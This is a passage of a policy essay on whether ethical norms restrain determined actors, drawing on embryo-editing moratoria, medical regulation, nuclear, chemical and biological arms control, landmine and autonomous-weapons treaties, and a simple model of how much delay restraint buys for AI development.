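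In May 2025, three professional and industry bodies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable genome editing. In a later statement, ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, they asked regulators, funders and journals to deny recognition to anyone who pursues it outside the rules, and governments to prevent medical tourism. Smith and Hunt (2026) repeated the case for delay in August in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, citing the lack of medical need, unproven safety and unsettled ethics.

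The usual model for such a moratorium is the pause on recombinant DNA research that microbiologists observed in 1974 and 1975. The committee that called for it, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, never proposed giving up the technology, and the researchers who paused expected to resume. Few laboratories could do the work, and many of the American ones relied on grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which in 1976 made safety guidelines a condition of its funding. The pause shows that scientists can stop together briefly when they expect to start again, but it is poor evidence that they would stop for ten years, or for good, while companies offered to pay for the research.

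### The start-ups

Three American start-ups with plans for embryo editing attracted attention in 2025, and two of them have already closed. Bootstrap Bio stopped work late that year. "We ran out of money," its chief executive, Chase Denecke, told WIRED, and he said he could not interest enough investors. Manhattan Genomics lasted about four months. Cathy Tie, one of its two founders, blamed a conflict between them, and the other, Eriona Hysolli, blamed disagreements over a Cayman Islands company with the same name.

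Neither account mentions ethics. Disapproval may still have made investors harder to find, since few funds want to tell their backers they are funding designer babies. But Denecke did not say so, and many biotechnology start-ups fail for lack of money. The third company, Preventive, however, appeared in October 2025 with $30 million from investors including Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Preventive says it will publish all its findings and avoid clinical trials until the technology is proven safe, according to Business Standard (2025).

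Whatever their investors think, American companies cannot lawfully start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. They would need the FDA's permission, and for about ten years Congress has forbidden the agency to consider any clinical study involving such an embryo, through a rider of roughly a hundred words in its annual spending bills. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, told Undark that the rider has "held a line" and bought time for debate. But Congress has to renew it every year, and Manhattan Genomics was lobbying to revise it.

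A company can also go abroad. Denecke suggested in a podcast that Bootstrap Bio might test gene editing on adults in Próspera, an economic zone in Honduras known for its loose regulation of clinical studies. The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive was considering the United Arab Emirates. South Africa is another possible destination, because its health department's 2024 guidelines have a more encouraging tone than other countries'. Berry told the Berkeley meeting that a well-funded group working abroad could probably implant edited embryos within 12 to 24 months, whereas the bodies behind the moratorium thought the safety research alone would take much more than a decade.

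This is jurisdiction shopping, but nobody is known to have gone beyond planning. A private contract may be harder to get around than another country's law. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts, which developed two newer and more precise forms of CRISPR, licenses them to companies on condition that nobody uses them to modify the human germline. A start-up in Honduras could ignore that condition, but it might then struggle to sell its business or raise money in countries where the patents apply.

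Research on embryos that nobody intends to implant has meanwhile advanced. In June 2026, a team under Dieter Egli at Columbia University reported in a preprint that it had edited human embryos at the single-cell stage. It used base editing, one of those newer methods, which avoids cutting both strands of the DNA. The embryos had few unintended changes, but they survived only when the team delivered the editing tool as a protein, and most were mosaics. The team called clinical use premature.

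Alexis Komor of the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American that a "gentleman's agreement" had limited embryo editing in American academic laboratories, and that Columbia's team may have broken it. She feared that the study would open the way to enhancement. Egli disagreed, saying that the toxicity his team had found could not be justified without a medical need. He added that two committees had reviewed the work and an independent ethicist had assessed their review. The study's funding came from private and foreign sources, including Genomic Prediction, which tests IVF embryos, so the federal funding ban did not apply.

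The agreement had never been complete, since researchers at Oregon Health & Science University had also edited embryos. Still, the study is a good example of how an unwritten norm weakens. Egli's team broke no law and went through more review than it had to. Each such step makes the next one look more ordinary, the reverse of Glover's spiral of refusal.

Tie founded Origin Genomics in March 2026, promising to correct genes for severe inherited diseases, to operate only in the United States and to submit its research to independent ethical review. In September the company argued that it may be time to reconsider the ban, as Stein (2026) reported in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*. Because the company has promised to stay in the United States, it can't produce a gene-edited baby until Congress drops the rider or the law changes in some other way. Its plan therefore suggests that restraint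 can work, contrary to Tie's opinion, which gave Kleeman's *‘There is no way to stop this’* (2026) its headline.

### Covid challenge trials

The incentives were far larger in 2020, when a covid vaccine was worth billions of dollars to its maker and might save millions of lives. Some scientists proposed testing vaccines faster through human challenge trials, in which researchers vaccinate volunteers and then deliberately infect them. In an ordinary trial, researchers give one group the vaccine and another a placebo, then wait for enough people to catch the disease in daily life. Pfizer's trial needed more than 40,000 participants and Moderna's about 30,000, while a challenge trial might have needed around a hundred.

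The bioethicist Nir Eyal and the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith argued for the trials in March 2020, saying that young, healthy volunteers could reasonably accept the risk. Tens of thousands of people signed up with 1Day Sooner, a group that campaigned for the trials. Opponents answered that doctors had no reliable treatment for a volunteer who became gravely ill, that nobody knew the long-term effects of infection, and that results in people of 25 might not hold for people of 80. In May the World Health Organization published eight criteria that an acceptable trial would have to meet.

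No company used a challenge trial to get one of the first covid vaccines approved. British researchers received ethical approval for a challenge study in February 2021, two months after mass vaccination had begun. They gave the virus to 36 volunteers aged 18 to 29 to learn how the disease develops, and they tested no vaccine. About half the volunteers became infected, and none became seriously ill.

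The need for drug approval explains much of this restraint. A vaccine company makes money only if a regulator accepts its data, so it has nothing to gain from a secret trial. He Jiankui, by contrast, could forge his papers because he needed nobody's permission once the embryos were in the clinic. Each vaccine company also knew that a volunteer's death could turn the public against its vaccine. Even Russia, which approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020 before the main trial had finished, is not known to have run a challenge trial.

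The temptation to run challenge trials was smaller than it first appears, though. Researchers would have needed months to prepare a suitable strain of the virus and find a safe dose. Regulators would still have wanted safety data from thousands of people. And covid was spreading so fast that ordinary trials produced results within months. If infections had been rare, the pressure to run challenge trials would have been much greater, and researchers might have abandoned the norm.

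The research group AI Impacts counts challenge trials among the valuable technologies that people have chosen not to use, and supporters of the trials think this caution led to avoidable deaths. Restraint can succeed and still be a mistake, because a committee with the power to stop a reckless experiment can also stop a useful one.

### Stem-cell clinics and missing results

Businesses that sell unproven stem-cell treatments have spread in the United States without needing approval, grants or publications. They typically take cells from a patient's fat or bone marrow, process them and inject them back, for conditions from arthritis to Parkinson's disease. Patients pay for the treatment themselves. The bioethicist Leigh Turner and the biologist Paul Knoepfler counted 351 of these businesses in 2016. By March 2021, Turner had found 1,480, which ran 2,754 clinics.

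All of this was public. The clinics advertised online, and some listed their treatments on the official US register of trials, which made them look like research. Scientific societies condemned the clinics for years, and doctors described three women who had lost much or all of their sight after a Florida clinic injected cells into both of their eyes. Many of the people who ran the clinics were licensed doctors, so state medical boards could have disciplined them, but seldom did.

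The clinics also argued that a patient's own cells are not legally a drug, so the FDA had no authority over them. The agency disagreed, but in 2017 it announced that it would mostly hold off enforcement for three years to give businesses time to comply, and it later extended the period to May 2021. The number of clinics grew in the meantime. A federal judge ordered the Florida company to stop in 2019, and in 2024 an appeals court ruled for the FDA in a similar case from California. But Florida's legislature then passed a law that, since July 2025, has let doctors offer some stem-cell treatments the FDA has not approved, mostly for pain, wounds and joint problems.

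Mittelstadt's description of medicine as a profession whose principles are backed by legal and professional penalties is therefore true of only some parts of medicine. The clinics' doctors had the same training and licences as other doctors, but they had customers who would pay them directly and a regulator that was slow to act.

The failure to report clinical trials is stranger, because reporting is a legal duty and most of the people who neglect it work for respectable institutions. Researchers are more likely to publish good results than bad ones, so doctors can end up with an overly favorable view of a drug. A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many trials to post their results on a public register, generally within a year of finishing. The penalty for not doing so can exceed $10,000 a day.

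Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials that were due to report results under the rules that took effect in 2017. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41 per cent of them. By September 2019 about 64 per cent had results, including those posted late, and the government had not fined anyone. Drug companies did considerably better than universities and hospitals. Companies deal with the FDA constantly and employ people to meet its requirements, while a professor whose grant has ended may have nobody to do the paperwork.

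Later figures are little better. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general examined 72 NIH-funded trials whose results were due in 2019 or 2020. Sponsors had reported results on time for 35, late for 12 and not at all for 25. The NIH kept funding those who had failed to comply. The FDA sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law. It had sent very few preliminary warning letters, but the great majority of recipients soon posted the missing results.

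### What AI development shares with medicine

The medical cases differ in whether outsiders could see the conduct, what the people involved needed from institutions, and whether anyone used the penalties.

| Case | Visible at the time? | What they needed from others | Penalties in practice | Did the norm hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He Jiankui, 2016–18 | No | A fertility clinic, which his team deceived | Prison, afterwards | No |
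| Heritable editing since 2018 | Partly | Regulators' permission, investors, patent licences | Prison in China, no route to approval in the US | Yes, as far as anyone knows |
| Covid challenge trials | Yes | Drug approval | Refusal of approval | Yes |
| Stem-cell clinics | Yes | Paying patients | Few, and late | No |
| Reporting of trial results | Yes | Little, once a trial had ended | No fines by 2020, few warnings | Under half on time |

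Public visibility restrained misconduct less than one might expect. Anyone could look up the stem-cell clinics or the missing trial results, yet both problems continued for years. Visibility mattered when an institution was ready to act on the information, as regulators would have been with a challenge trial. Large penalties also did little when they were not enforced. The norms held best where people needed an institution's consent to get what they wanted, and where that institution checked beforehand.

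AI developers face almost nothing like this. In most countries a company can release a general-purpose model without asking a regulator first. The exception is AI sold as a medical device, which does have to get through medicine's strongest control. A program that looks for tumours in scans generally needs FDA clearance before an American hospital can buy it. A general chatbot that people ask about their symptoms usually does not, even though it may use similar technology.

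AI should be easier to govern than embryo editing in one way, because leading models are hard to train in secret. He Jiankui needed only a small team and a clinic he could deceive, but a company can hardly hide the data centre that trains a leading model from its suppliers or its government. Outsiders know much less about what the company does with the model before release. The many small operators who adapt open-weight models are more like the stem-cell clinics, since they need no approval and may have customers ready to pay.

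AI companies depend on chip makers, cloud providers and investors, any of which could in principle make ethical review a condition of doing business. Stanford's panel did this with research grants, and the Broad Institute does it with patents. But a cloud provider earns more when its customers train larger models, so it has less reason to refuse a customer than a drug regulator has to reject a bad trial.

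## What weapons control shows about norms and determined states

The controls that work best in medicine mostly cannot be used against states, because a government that wants a weapon does not need a licence, a grant or a drug regulator's approval. States can inspect and punish one another only as far as the most powerful states allow. If norms can restrain a state that feels threatened, the bypass critique is too pessimistic.

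### Szilard's attempt to keep fission quiet

In January 1939 physicists in America learned that two chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom. Leo Szilard saw that if each splitting atom released two or more neutrons, they could split more atoms in a chain reaction, perhaps an explosive one. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who was working on the same question in Paris, to warn him that American physicists might try to keep such results out of print.

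By the middle of March, Szilard and Enrico Fermi had both found the extra neutrons, in separate experiments at Columbia University. Fermi disliked secrecy but accepted a compromise. The two groups sent their papers to the Physical Review and asked the editor to delay printing them, so they could claim priority without revealing their results. Physicists in Britain were willing to cooperate.

Joliot's group in Paris did not agree to withhold its results. It had already published its first evidence that fission releases neutrons, and in April it replied that the proposal was reasonable but too late, since the American press had reported on related work. The Columbia physicists then released their papers, and on 22 April the Paris group published an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. Within days, German physicists had written to two government departments about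 the possible uses of fission, and Germany had a uranium programme before the end of the month.

The pause failed much as the bypass critique predicts, because one capable group was enough to end it. But Joliot was competing for scientific credit, not trying to build a weapon for anyone, and he had little assurance that everyone else would stay silent. An earlier and better-organised appeal might have persuaded him, though it could hardly have included the physicists in Berlin.

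Szilard had more success persuading colleagues to withhold results in 1940, once the war had given them a common enemy. Fermi had measured how few neutrons carbon absorbs and found that a reactor could use cheap graphite to slow them down. He objected to keeping the result secret, but George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia, sided with Szilard. In Germany, Walther Bothe's own measurement of carbon's absorption was much too high, and the German programme relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much Bothe's mistake mattered. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton asked Szilard whether to hold back a speculative paper on getting atomic energy from the common form of uranium, and then withheld it. The historian Spencer Weart found that the physicists' self-censorship took more than a year from the first attempts to become fairly complete.

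Even this success had a side effect, because in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on fission and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. After the war, veterans of the bomb project campaigned against scientific secrecy. According to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*, they argued that Soviet scientists could discover the same facts for themselves, so secrecy would at best slightly delay the emergence of another nuclear power. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, with some help from spies.

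The physicists who kept quiet in 1940 also wanted their own side to have the bomb first, so their silence was a wartime precaution. It is weak evidence that scientists would withhold a technology from everyone, including themselves.

### Biological and chemical weapons

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbade its members to develop, produce or stockpile them. Bill Joy took this as his model for relinquishment. But the convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, which had helped to write it, secretly expanded its programme soon after signing. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that appeared to do civilian research.

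In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Outsiders learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Some Soviet officials had apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating too, and nobody could disprove this without inspections.

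The Soviet program is one of the clearest cases of a determined developer ignoring a norm. The convention still achieved something, since the United States destroyed its arsenal and did not rebuild it when the Soviet deception came to light. No government today claims a right to biological weapons. But the United States lost little by giving them up, because germs are slow and unpredictable on a battlefield and can infect the side that releases them.

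Governments have not fixed the convention's main weakness, its lack of an inspection system. Negotiations to create one collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that the convention and a Security Council resolution already provide a legal basis for making companies screen orders for synthetic DNA. States would only need to agree that the texts require this screening, but according to the article, agreement is likely to be difficult in the present political climate.

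The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, created an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Over more than two decades, its inspectors watched members destroy their stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes in total, in what was probably the largest verified disarmament in history. The United States destroyed the last of these stockpiles in July 2023.

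The inspectors could monitor the destruction of declared weapons only. Russia announced in September 2017 that it had finished destroying its stockpile. Six months later, somebody poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok nerve agent, a type developed in Soviet laboratories. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility.

Syria tested the system more severely. In August 2013 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus; the American government estimated more than 1,400 deaths. Under threat of American air strikes, President Bashar al-Assad joined the convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but he kept some back. International investigators concluded that his forces used sarin again in 2017, and chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical, several times. Russia protected him in the Security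 Council. The convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, the strongest penalty they imposed. A rebel offensive overthrew Assad in December 2024.

The 2013 deal with Syria removed most of Assad's declared chemical weapons during a civil war, which disapproval alone had failed to do. It worked while Assad believed that the Americans might bomb him, and he went back to using gas when bombing seemed less likely.

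### The bomb that most countries never built

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine countries have them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, recognises five of these as nuclear states. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined it. The ninth, North Korea, joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

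North Korea fits the bypass critique well. Its government accepted sanctions and isolation in one of Asia's poorest countries to get nuclear weapons, and no outside power was willing to fight a war to stop it. But North Korea was the only country to leave the nonproliferation treaty in its first 50 years, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, by the Washington research institute CSIS. CSIS adds that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections.

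Many more governments began pursuing a bomb and then stopped. Matthijs Maas, writing for Verfassungsblog, counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, and says they abandoned most of them. Sweden gave up its plans in the 1960s after years of domestic argument. South Korea and Taiwan stopped largely because the United States, which protected both, insisted on it. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. Ethics influenced some of these decisions, but American protection and threats probably mattered more.

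Building a nuclear bomb also has a chokepoint. It requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and for a long time only a few countries sold the equipment to make either one. India's 1974 test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied after India promised to use it peacefully. The next year, seven supplier countries began to coordinate their exports, and by 1977 they had agreed on a list of goods to control.

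Jeffrey Kaplow, a political scientist, offers a further explanation in *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022). Governments are reluctant to give up the bomb unless they expect others to do the same. Each year with few violations makes them more confident that others will, while evidence of widespread cheating makes them more likely to cheat. Kaplow finds this reasoning in Japan's deliberations about building a bomb and in Australian and Swiss decisions about joining the treaty, and he supports it with statistical tests. If he is right, the simple formula for the chance that anyone builds a system overestimates that chance when a norm is working and underestimates it when the norm has begun to fail, because the formula treats each actor's choice as independent.

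### Did the treaty cause the restraint?

It is hard to credit the NPT with preventing proliferation because countries chose whether to join. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes three hypothetical types of member. The first never wanted a bomb and signed gladly. The second wanted one but joined under pressure from allies, then found that inspections made a secret programme too risky. The third has a new government that wants a bomb and regrets its predecessor's signature. The treaty restrains only the second and third types, but all three look alike in the data because governments with nuclear ambitions have strong reasons to hide them.

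Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six linked membership in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for the possibility that countries joined because they already had little interest in nuclear weapons. They used what was known about each country's circumstances to estimate how likely it was to ratify the treaty in each year. They then matched members with non-members that had seemed about equally likely to join, and compared what the two groups did.

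In the matched sample, a country outside the treaty had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year. A member had a 1.14 per cent chance, about a sixth as high.

Matching can account only for differences that researchers can measure, and they can't measure a leader's private wish for a bomb. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse their result. CSIS calls the study the most credible statistical answer so far, but warns that the question may be impossible to settle, because history ran only once and nobody assigned membership at random. The study is evidence of a real effect, though the true gap between similar countries could be much smaller than sixfold.

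The third type of treaty member that CSIS describes shows how a treaty can bind a government that no longer believes in it. A new leader who wants a bomb has to expel the inspectors first, which alerts every rival. Google had no such obstacle when it withdrew its pledge on weapons, and needed only to publish a blog post.

### Taboos on using a weapon

Some political scientists argue that states hold back from using a weapon, even when they have it and could use it without much risk, because its use has become unthinkable or shameful. Richard Price made this argument about chemical weapons in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997). Governments agreed at The Hague in 1899 not to use shells designed to spread poison gas, before armies had any that worked. Germany released gas at Ypres in 1915, and its enemies responded with gas of their own. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas again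 but still allowed states to own it.

In the Second World War the main powers held large stocks of poison gas but did not use them against one another on the battlefields of Europe. Price thought that neither the limits of gas as a weapon nor fear of retaliation could fully explain this. High explosives and fire are also cruel, but only gas had acquired a stigma, so leaders had to justify using it in a way they did not have to justify an air raid. He also thought that a taboo could survive violations, since offenders usually deny them and others condemn them. Assad, for example, denied every chemical attack his forces were accused of.

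Fear of retaliation still explains much of the restraint. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, Japan used gas in China, and Iraq used it against Iran and its own Kurdish citizens in the 1980s, all against people who could not easily retaliate. Jeffrey Legro, another political scientist, attributed restraint in the Second World War to military culture, because officers trained for other kinds of fighting saw gas as a nuisance. The best evidence for Price's view comes from the Pacific war in 1945, when American planners considered using gas against Japanese troops dug into island caves. The United States did not use it, even though Japan had little ability to retaliate.

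Nina Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) examines why American presidents did not use nuclear weapons in Korea, Vietnam or the 1991 Gulf War, against enemies that had none. She found that some officials felt constrained by public revulsion even when they did not share it. In 1953 the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, complained about the taboo and wanted to get rid of it. The United States later lost the Vietnam War, in which more than 58,000 of its soldiers died, without using nuclear weapons. By the time of that war, she argues, many officials had come to accept the prohibition themselves.

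Nuclear weapons may instead have gone unused because China or the Soviet Union might have entered these wars, and because guerrillas in a jungle were poor targets for an atomic bomb. Both considerations appear in the records alongside the moral ones. Public opposition to nuclear use may also be weaker than Tannenwald's account requires. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino (2017) asked Americans about an imaginary war with Iran in which a nuclear strike on a city would kill 100,000 civilians and spare an estimated 20,000 American soldiers. A majority approved of the strike. If it is mainly officials and diplomats who hold the taboo, its strength depends on who is in office.

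Both books are about taboos against using a weapon, and neither taboo stopped anyone from building it. By the mid-1980s the United States and the Soviet Union together had more than 60,000 nuclear warheads. A similar taboo could restrain AI that harms people only when somebody decides to use it against them, such as a system for tracking dissidents, but not a model that is dangerous as soon as a laboratory has trained it.

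### Whether treaties work in general

The NPT may be an exceptional treaty. Steven Hoffman and colleagues spent ten years collecting evidence on treaties of every kind and published the results in 2022. According to Hoffman's summary, Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, they searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records, found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, and pooled the 82 of higher quality.

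Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Hoffman's team found no measurable effect for treaties on security, the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises or maritime affairs. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that the team also compared four features that negotiators can write into a treaty. Enforcement provisions, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were associated with better results, but procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not.

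This is a serious problem for anyone who expects a declaration of principles to restrain states. Some governments may even behave worse after signing. The team associated the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with increases in child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments gain diplomatic credit for signing and face few consequences for breaking their word; this resembles ethics washing.

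Another finding is more favourable to ethics. Studies found larger effects when they measured from a treaty's signing than from its ratification, and no effects when they measured from the date it became law. Poirier and Hoffman infer that negotiating and signing change behaviour through persuasion and shared expectations, and that this may matter more than the legal mechanisms that follow. The two findings are hard to reconcile because enforcement normally needs those mechanisms.

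The study has limits that matter for weapons. To compare outcomes as different as tariffs and torture, it converted each result into a Z-statistic, which measures how clearly an effect stands out from chance and depends partly on the amount of data. The pooled figures therefore don't reliably show how large an effect was. Failing to detect an effect of security treaties also doesn't show that there is none, especially with few good studies. And governments may accept penalties mostly in treaties they already intend to keep.

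Fuhrmann and Lupu's result is less at odds with this than it seems, because a treaty without penalties can still work if a powerful state is prepared to enforce it. The NPT's text contains no penalties, but other governments have imposed their own through sanctions and export controls, and occasionally by bombing nuclear sites, as Israel did in Iraq in 1981 and Israel and the United States did in Iran in 2025.

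### Technologies left unbuilt

Maas thinks that people underestimate states' restraint because they mostly remember the weapons that states built and the treaties they broke. Weapons that states planned but never built get little attention, and some governments probably dropped projects without leaving any public record.

Besides the cancelled nuclear programmes, his survey includes several weapons that states considered and gave up. Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, proposed a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned "death dust", radioactive material to be scattered over enemy territory. American engineers worked on nuclear-powered aircraft and a nuclear-powered cruise missile. During the Vietnam War, American forces seeded clouds to lengthen the monsoon, a practice a treaty later outlawed.

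An obvious objection is that many of these projects were bad ideas. A nuclear aircraft needs heavy shielding to protect its crew, and a bomb that could destroy a region has few military uses that smaller bombs can't serve. If the projects were abandoned because they were expensive or impractical, they don't show that anyone would resist a technology that worked, and advanced AI plainly works.

Maas accepts that this explains some cases, and that motives are hard to untangle, but he argues that people too readily assume it explains all of them. Once a state has abandoned a weapon, observers conclude that the weapon could never have worked, and that the state would otherwise have raced to acquire it. In a few cases he finds real concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure. He judges the record of restraint imperfect, but better than one would expect if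 states had simply pursued their interests.

The abandoned nuclear programmes are Maas's strongest evidence, because the bomb clearly worked. His other examples are weaker, and events since 2022 have undermined some of them. The United States cancelled its nuclear-powered cruise missile in 1964, but Russia built one and announced a long test flight in October 2025. Maas also listed American plans for missile defences in space, which the Trump administration revived in 2025 as part of its Golden Dome programme. In both cases, restraint lasted for decades and ended when a government wanted the weapon again. We also can't tell from a list of examples how often states hold back, since nobody has counted all the weapons they considered.

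### Leaving the landmine treaty

The treaty against anti-personnel landmines owes more to moral campaigning than any other major arms agreement. A coalition of charities and middle-sized governments, led by Canada, wrote it in 1997 after negotiations among the larger powers had produced only weak limits. It has no inspection body and no penalties. More than 160 countries have joined and destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines.

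The United States, Russia and China did not join the treaty banning antipersonnel mines, but the norm against these weapons had some influence on the United States. It stopped exporting them in 1992, and its forces used almost none for about three decades after the 1991 Gulf War.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, in which it laid mines on a vast scale, persuaded several of its neighbours that they could no longer safely keep to the ban. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. They were the first countries to withdraw. Ukraine, also a member, announced in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty does not provide for suspension or let a country leave during a war.

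All five had been willing members that kept the rule for years, and they followed the withdrawal procedure, with its six months' notice. Their governments argued that they could not defend a long border against an army that had never accepted the ban. The withdrawals illustrate the bypass critique, since a determined state outside the norm led careful ones to give it up. Anthropic's promise to pause lapsed on similar reasoning, though the company was worried about rivals it expected to face, while the Baltic states were worried about an army already at war.

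The treaty achieved something despite the withdrawals. The mines its members destroyed can no longer injure anyone, and the great majority of members have stayed. But most of those that stayed do not border Russia, so they have been much less tempted to leave.

### Talks on autonomous weapons

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty to which members add protocols on particular arms. In 1995 members added a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them in war. Armies could still use lasers to aim and to measure distance, so they gave up little.

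The CCW decides by consensus, so in practice every member has a veto. In December 2024, 166 countries backed a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons and only three opposed it, but such resolutions are not binding. Supporters hoped that the CCW's review conference in November 2026 would finally open negotiations on a treaty. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 governments in favour of one.

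The conference did not open them. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the two countries gradually weakened the proposal over its last days.

| Stage | What states would agree to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a protocol, or an "instrument or instruments" |
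| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to specify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and its delegation reportedly claimed to have no instructions from Moscow allowing it to agree to any negotiations. Løvold plainly wanted a treaty, but Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the result to American and Russian opposition. The expert group will keep drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the text should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026).

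Løvold concludes that governments that want rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. The landmine campaign did that in 1996 and got its treaty the following year. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could stigmatize them and influence the companies that supply parts and software. But it would still leave out two of the states most able to build the weapons, and after the Baltic withdrawals, a country that borders one of those states would have good reason to hesitate before signing.

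### What restraint has depended on

States gave up weapons most readily when they had little use for them. Biological weapons and blinding lasers were marginal to how armies fought, and Finland saw mines the same way until 2022. Advanced AI is different, because governments expect it to improve almost everything their armed forces do, and companies expect to make money from it. Maas notes that some abandoned projects had long, uncertain development with no profitable products along the way, and that a single institution often controlled them. AI developers sell each model while they build the next, and no single institution could stop AI development.

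The bans that lasted also drew a line everyone could recognise. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, pointed out that "no gas" is a rule enemies can keep without discussing it, whereas "some gas" would need an agreement on how much and where. A line for military AI is harder to draw. The same model may be used to translate documents and rank targets, and a software update may be enough to let a drone that now requires a human decision act without one.

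That makes inspection difficult too. OPCW inspectors could weigh barrels of mustard agent, and nuclear inspectors can measure uranium, but someone examining a drone cannot easily tell how much its software decides. Training the largest models is easier to detect because of the chips it needs.

AI also lacks the powerful sponsors that the nuclear regime had. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb, and Washington could offer allies protection in exchange for giving up their weapons programmes. The United States and Russia are resisting the rules on autonomous weapons.

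States may accept narrower rules. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The rule is clear, and each side has an obvious interest in the other keeping it. But there are no inspectors, and neither government is known to have wanted to let AI make that decision.

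## What delay is worth

Russia revived the nuclear-powered cruise missile decades after the United States had cancelled its own, and Axon began testing face recognition six and a half years after its ethics board advised against it. In both cases restraint arguably only delayed the technology, as it often does. How much that matters depends on the kind of harm and on what people do in the meantime.

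Some harms continue for as long as a technology is in use. If a faulty face-recognition system would cause a hundred wrongful arrests a year, a three-year delay prevents three hundred of them, even if the police then buy the same system. Other harms happen once. Suppose a new AI system has a 10 per cent chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe when somebody first runs it. A three-year delay gives everyone three more years, which is worth a good deal, but the risk is still 10 per cent unless somebody uses the time to make the system safer, pass a law or learn more about the danger.

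Delay also has drawbacks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later, and that AI might cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He still wanted to slow the technology down, on the condition that we "make wise use of the time we gain."

### A model of waiting time

The formula for the chance that at least one of several independent actors builds a system also gives the average wait until one does. Suppose each of N actors has probability p of building it in any year, until one does. The chance that at least one builds it in a given year is then q = 1 − (1 − p)^N, and the average wait is 1/q years, counting the year in which it happens. If ten actors each have a 5 per cent chance, again an invented figure, q is about 0.40 and the average wait is about 2.5 years.

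| Actors who might build the system | Average wait |
|---|---|
| Ten, each at 5% a year | 2.5 years |
| Five, each at 5% | 4.4 years |
| One at 5% | 20 years |
| One at 90%, and nine at 5% | 1.07 years |
| One at 90%, and nobody else | 1.11 years |

Persuading five of the ten hesitant actors to give up adds nearly two years of delay, and persuading four of the remaining five adds more than fifteen years. Each additional actor persuaded adds more delay than the one before, so a norm that most developers accept may achieve much less than one that nearly all accept. But if one of the ten is determined rather than hesitant, persuading the other nine adds only about 16 days.

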